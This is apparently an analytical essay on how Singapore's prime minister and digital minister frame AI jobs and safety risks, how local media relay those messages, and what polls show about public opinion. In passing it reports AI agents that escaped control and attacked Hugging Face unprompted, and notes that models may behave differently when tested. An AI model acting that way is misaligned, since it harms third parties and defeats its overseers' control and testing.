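The table sorts five official statements by the problem the speaker names, its cause and the remedy. The Star's *Singapore prioritises jobs amid a fragmenting world and the rise of AI* (2025) and Tabla (2025), a Singapore weekly, reported the first. CNA's *Budget 2026 debate* (2026) and *PM Wong pledges 'new and better' jobs as AI disrupts industries* covered the next two. The fourth comes from the official text of Wong's *National Day Rally 2026* (2026), and the fifth from The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*.

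| Statement | Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, National Day Rally, August 2025 | AI may replace entire jobs | New technology, at a time of tariffs and US–China rivalry | Put jobs first and help firms, especially small ones, to use AI |
| Wong, budget debate, February 2026 | "Jobless growth" and fewer entry-level jobs | Companies lean on AI and train fewer workers | Invest in workers, with a plan for each industry |
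| Wong, May Day Rally, May 2026 | Some jobs will disappear, and people struggle to keep up | One person with AI agents can do the work of a team | Training, and six months' free use of premium AI tools for people who take selected courses |
| Wong, National Day Rally, August 2026 | Drivers may lose their livelihoods, and AI agents may do what nobody wanted | Driverless vehicles; more capable agents with less supervision | Gradual introduction and retraining; safeguards at home and abroad |
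| Teo, LinkedIn post, September 2026 | People will not rely on a technology they do not trust | Safeguards for advanced AI are unfinished | Testing and standards, developed alongside adoption |

Wong became blunter about jobs in the first half of 2026. In February he told Parliament that the evidence so far did not point to widespread displacement, though no economic law guaranteed that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. In May he told union leaders that change would come faster than anything they had seen, and promised to protect every worker, though not every job.

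The technology part of Wong's August speech contains roughly 375 words on what AI does for small firms and patients, 340 on jobs and 235 on AI agents that escape control. Nearly all the words on jobs concern taxi and private-hire drivers, who face competition from driverless vehicles. Wong compared this to the arrival of ride-hailing apps, which Singapore allowed while supporting the drivers. He said little about the prospects of office workers, whose jobs generative AI is more likely to affect, although he had discussed entry-level professional jobs in February.

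The shorter passage on control is closer to what safety researchers worry about. Wong recounted the Hugging Face incident and stressed that nobody had told OpenAI's agent to attack. He blamed the lack of common international rules on the major powers, which want to move faster than their competitors. He proposed that coalitions of countries and companies work on practical safeguards, and promised that people would "remain in control". He did not call for slower development. He also did not mention the Singapore Consensus or the AI Safety Institute in this part of the speech, so the government missed one of its best chances to tell the public about them.

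### Safety as a reason to adopt AI

Teo published her comparison with aviation on 17 September, five days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. She argued that passengers and crew board a plane because thousands of rules on building, servicing and flying it make them confident they will arrive, and that civil aviation would never have grown without that assurance. She wrote that AI will eventually need a similar system, and that the work has to begin now, while people are already adopting the technology.

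On this view, safety makes growth possible rather than competing with it. The 2025 Singapore Consensus likewise argues in its abstract that a trusted ecosystem gives "maximal space for innovation while avoiding backlash". Teo returned to the theme a week later, saying that with no ready playbook on AI safety, Singapore had decided to be clear about its purpose, which was to improve people's lives (AsiaOne, *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision*, 2026).

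The comparison works for harms to people who choose to use a product. A bank whose chatbot leaks customers' details will lose customers, so it has a commercial reason to prevent leaks. The comparison works less well for the escaped agents, because the company they attacked was not their user. A developer's customers can be satisfied with a system that endangers other people. The link between safety and adoption is weakest for catastrophic risk, because a public backlash would come too late to prevent the harm.

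The Independent Singapore's *Amid global calls for AI slowdown, Minister Josephine Teo shares her take* quotes a reader who raised a different objection. The reader wrote that engineers know an aeroplane's operating limits and that a plane does not rewrite its own operating logic, whereas an AI system's behaviour can change with its training and use. This is a good reason to doubt that certifying an AI model once would be enough. It is a weaker objection to Teo's broader point, since she did not claim that the same tests would work for aeroplanes and AI.

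Aviation's rules also took decades to develop. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* traces them from a 1919 convention in Paris to the founding of the United Nations' aviation body in 1947. Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, thinks rules for AI can develop much faster because the goal, independent safety checks that other countries trust, is already known. That is optimistic, because researchers do not yet know how to check some of the most important properties, such as whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Hassan Shahidi, who runs the American non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, noted in the same article that aviation learned through accidents and urged the AI industry not to wait for a catastrophe.

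### How the press passes the message on

The comparison with aviation reached readers in at least three of Singapore's official languages within a day. Berita Harian's *AI mungkin perlu peraturan keselamatan mirip sektor penerbangan bagi raih kepercayaan* (2026), in Malay, follows The Straits Times' report almost sentence for sentence. The headline of Lianhe Zaobao's *杨莉明：AI须像民航业 建立安全保障赢得信任* (2026), in Chinese, says that AI "must" build safeguards as aviation did, which is firmer than The Straits Times' "may need". SPH Media owns all three newspapers and receives government funding, so the three reports are not independent judgements that the post was important.

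Even so, the newspapers also reported more alarming views. The Straits Times put the minister's post beside warnings of large-scale cyberattacks and bioterrorism. It also quoted an AI researcher who had just left Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The same article gave readers an alarming message from California and a reassuring one from Singapore, and it is hard to guess which had more effect.

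Coverage also changed the emphasis of the August speech. The Straits Times' *NDR 2026* (2026) put the promise to workers in its headline and mentioned the escaped agent further down. An AI-generated summary above the article says that Wong discussed AI "misuse", although the point of his example was that nobody had misused the agent. The government's *NDR 2026* (2026) on gov.sg, by contrast, opens with Wong's promise about safeguards and human control.

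Malay Mail (2026) reported the latest Ipsos poll as evidence of Malaysian optimism. The newspaper led with the finding that 82% of Malaysians said AI tools had saved them time at work, compared with 62% of people worldwide. It also reported that Malaysians were less sure about the job market and the national economy.

A content analysis could show what people usually read about AI, which a handful of articles about a few events cannot. Researchers would collect a year's articles on AI from the main newspapers in each country, have two people classify the problem, cause and remedy described in each article, and check how often the two agreed. The most useful finding would be whether Singaporeans read more about job losses than Malaysians or Indonesians.

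### What the region's opinion-makers worry about

People who write about policy, advise ministers or run companies help decide which problems get attention. *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,008 of them for ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, between 5 January and 20 February 2026. The 246 Singaporean respondents included academics, officials, businesspeople and journalists.

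None of the survey's six sections is devoted to technology. Its question about the region's main challenges offers eight answers, from climate change to human rights, but AI is not one of them. AI is also missing from the eight geopolitical events in the next question. These lists suggest what the researchers considered central to regional affairs, but respondents may have been worried about AI and had no way to say so in either answer.

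Online scams come closest. When asked about their government's top concerns, 58% of Singaporean opinion-makers chose global scam operations, second only to American leadership under President Trump (77%). Scams and cybercrime were also the harms from AI that ordinary Singaporeans most often named to RSIS in 2024. The framing explanation predicts this agreement between opinion-makers and the public, but it would also arise if both groups had simply noticed how common scams are. Thai opinion-makers chose scams about as often (61%).

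In the survey by Lin and colleagues, print was among the three main news sources for 38% of Singaporean respondents, but for only 17% to 21% of those in the five neighbours. Social media was a main source for 70% of the Singaporeans, compared with 84% to 92% in the neighbours. An official message in established newspapers may therefore reach influential people more reliably in Singapore. However, the Singaporean respondents were relatively old, which could partly explain their greater use of print.

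### The neighbours' message

Governments in neighbouring countries also present AI mainly as a way to speed up economic development. Indonesia's national strategy for 2020–2045 directs AI towards health, public administration, education, food security and transport. Malaysia's five-year plan of July 2025 aims to make the country an "AI nation" by 2030. In Vietnam, the Communist Party's Resolution 57 of December 2024 treats science and digital technology as the main way to avoid falling behind other countries.

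Wong says much the same about small firms and hospitals, so the promise of growth cannot explain why Singaporeans are less excited. His repeated warnings about jobs might explain it, if leaders elsewhere warn less often. The documents are not a fair test of this, because a national plan is meant to sound ambitious and a prime minister speaking to trade unionists has to address their fears. Speeches to workers in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur would be a better comparison.

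When Singapore's neighbours have acted on an AI risk, they have focused on products and companies. Indonesia and Malaysia blamed Grok when they blocked it over sexual images, and Vietnam's AI law regulates companies' conduct. Teo puts more emphasis on unfinished science, which naturally calls for research and testing. That emphasis fits Singapore's policy, since the country has an AI safety institute and few binding rules.

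### How a message could change opinion

A speech changes national opinion only if people hear about it, remember the relevant part and believe it. Suppose half of Singaporeans hear about a speech, 40% of them remember the part about AI, and one in five of those become less nervous. Nervousness would then fall by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4 percentage points. These fractions are invented, but they show that even a prominent speech can have an effect too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

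An AsiaOne poll taken after the August speech provides some evidence about the second step. It asked people what they thought the government's top priority was. Among those who had followed the speech, nearly seven in ten said helping Singaporeans to start and raise families. This is unsurprising, since Wong spent only a few minutes on AI and also announced almost $70,000 in support for each child. In the same poll, 20% named helping people adapt to technological disruption as a major challenge for the government, compared with 24% for job security and 28% for the cost of living.

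Whether people believe a warning depends partly on who gives it. RSIS found low trust in international organisations, so a warning from Wong might persuade more people than the same warning from a panel of foreign scientists.

People are also harder to persuade when they already have their own views or experience. In 2025, 74% of Singaporeans told Ipsos they had a good understanding of AI, compared with 70% of Malaysians and 67% of people worldwide. Blackbox Research found that by mid-2026, 63% of Singaporeans thought AI tools had improved their quality of life over the past year, while 10% thought the tools had made it worse. Blackbox concludes that confidence will depend less on persuading people than on making work simpler and sharing the benefits more fairly.

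The public can also influence its leaders. In the February debate, Wong answered members of Parliament who had described the anxieties of workers and graduates. In May he listed questions Singaporeans were asking, including whether AI would replace their jobs and whether the next generation would still have good opportunities. PwC had found by 2025 that workers in Singapore were much less confident about their job security than a year earlier, so Wong's 2026 speeches cannot have caused that fall.

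On jobs, the Prime Minister seems to have followed public opinion at least as much as he led it. He may also have strengthened public worry about jobs, because workers who suspect that AI threatens theirs have more reason to think so once the head of government agrees. By contrast, there is little sign that many voters were asking about control of AI agents before Wong raised it, which he did soon after a well-publicised incident.

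### A rough test with the Ipsos polls

Ipsos finished interviews for its 2025 AI Monitor on 4 April 2025, about three weeks before the conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, and began the next round in March 2026. Comparing the two polls might show whether the Consensus and the publicity around it made Singaporeans more or less worried about AI.

Between the two polls, Ipsos found that nervousness in Singapore stayed at 58% and excitement fell by 6 points. In Malaysia, excitement also fell by 6 points and nervousness fell by 2, so the fall in Singapore does not look like an effect of how leaders and media there presented AI.

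Subtracting Malaysia's change from Singapore's removes whatever affected both countries equally, such as a new American chatbot. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. For excitement it is −6 − (−6) = 0. For nervousness it is 0 − (−2) = +2. Doing the same for earlier years, when there was no Consensus, shows how much the result moves anyway:

| Singapore's change minus Malaysia's, in points | Nervous | Excited |
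|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | +8 | +5 |
| 2024 to 2025 | −3 | −6 |
| 2025 to 2026 | +2 | 0 |

The year of the Consensus had the smallest differences of the three. The conclusion is the same if Singapore is compared with the average of all three neighbours instead of Malaysia. In that comparison, Singapore's change in nervousness was 0.3 points lower and its change in excitement was 2 points lower.

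This comparison gives no sign that the Consensus affected opinion in Singapore, but it is too weak a test to rule out an effect. Each difference combines four samples of about 500 people. The margin of error on the +2 for nervousness is 8.7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −7 to +11. The test would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were about 12 points or larger. If one in ten Singaporeans had heard of the Consensus, it could have moved the national figure by at most 10 points, even if it had changed all their minds.

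Larger samples would help, but a pollster who wanted the same chance of detecting a 2-point effect would have to interview about 19,000 people in each country each year. They would also leave other problems unsolved:

- Malaysia may not be a clean comparison. Its government led the work on ASEAN's AI safety network in the same year, so Malaysians may have received a similar message.
- Wong spoke about AI and jobs in August 2025 and again a few weeks before the 2026 interviews. A change in opinion could have come from those speeches instead of the Consensus.
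- The Consensus might reassure some people, because rival countries' experts can work together, and frighten others, because it discusses loss of control. The two effects could cancel out in the average.
- Ipsos asks about everyday products, not the advanced systems that the Consensus mostly covers.

The timing of the original gap is stronger evidence that official safety work did not cause it. Singapore and Malaysia already differed by 9 points in excitement about AI in mid-2023, before the Singapore government's second AI strategy, the AI Safety Institute and the Consensus meeting. Those policies could only have maintained the gap or changed it slightly.

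### What would show an effect

A survey experiment would be the most direct test of whether leaders' statements shape opinion. Researchers would randomly divide a sample of Singaporeans into four groups. The first would read Wong's passage on jobs, the second his account of the escaped agent, the third Teo's comparison with aviation and the fourth something unrelated. Because the groups are assigned at random, later differences in how nervous they are about AI would come from the texts. With 1,000 people in each group, the experiment would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a 6-point difference between any two groups.

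Running the same experiment in Malaysia would show whether Singaporeans and Malaysians react differently to the same words. Researchers could also tell half the readers that a text came from the Prime Minister and the other half that it came from foreign scientists, to find out how much the speaker matters. These experiments tend to exaggerate a message's effect, because they make people read something most would never have seen and usually measure the effect minutes later. Asking the same people again after a month would show how much of the effect lasts.

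Applying the results to the whole country would also require knowing how many people had come across the message. Asking only whether they had heard of the Singapore Consensus would overestimate this, since some respondents claim to recognise anything that sounds official. Pollsters can correct for this by also asking about a document that does not exist. If 9% said they had heard of the Consensus and 6% said the same of an invented "Singapore Declaration on Machine Ethics", actual awareness would be nearer 3%.

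The existing Singaporean polls were taken at the wrong times for a before-and-after comparison. RSIS did its interviews a year before the Consensus, and AsiaOne began its poll after Wong's August speech, with no earlier round to compare. If Ipsos keeps to its usual calendar, its spring 2027 poll will be its first since that speech and the July disclosure of the escaped agents. A rise in nervousness would be hard to interpret, because Singaporeans could have learned about the agents from Wong, from newspapers or from their phones. A larger rise in Singapore than in Malaysia would suggest that Wong's speech had an effect, but only an experiment could separate that effect from the effect of the events he described.
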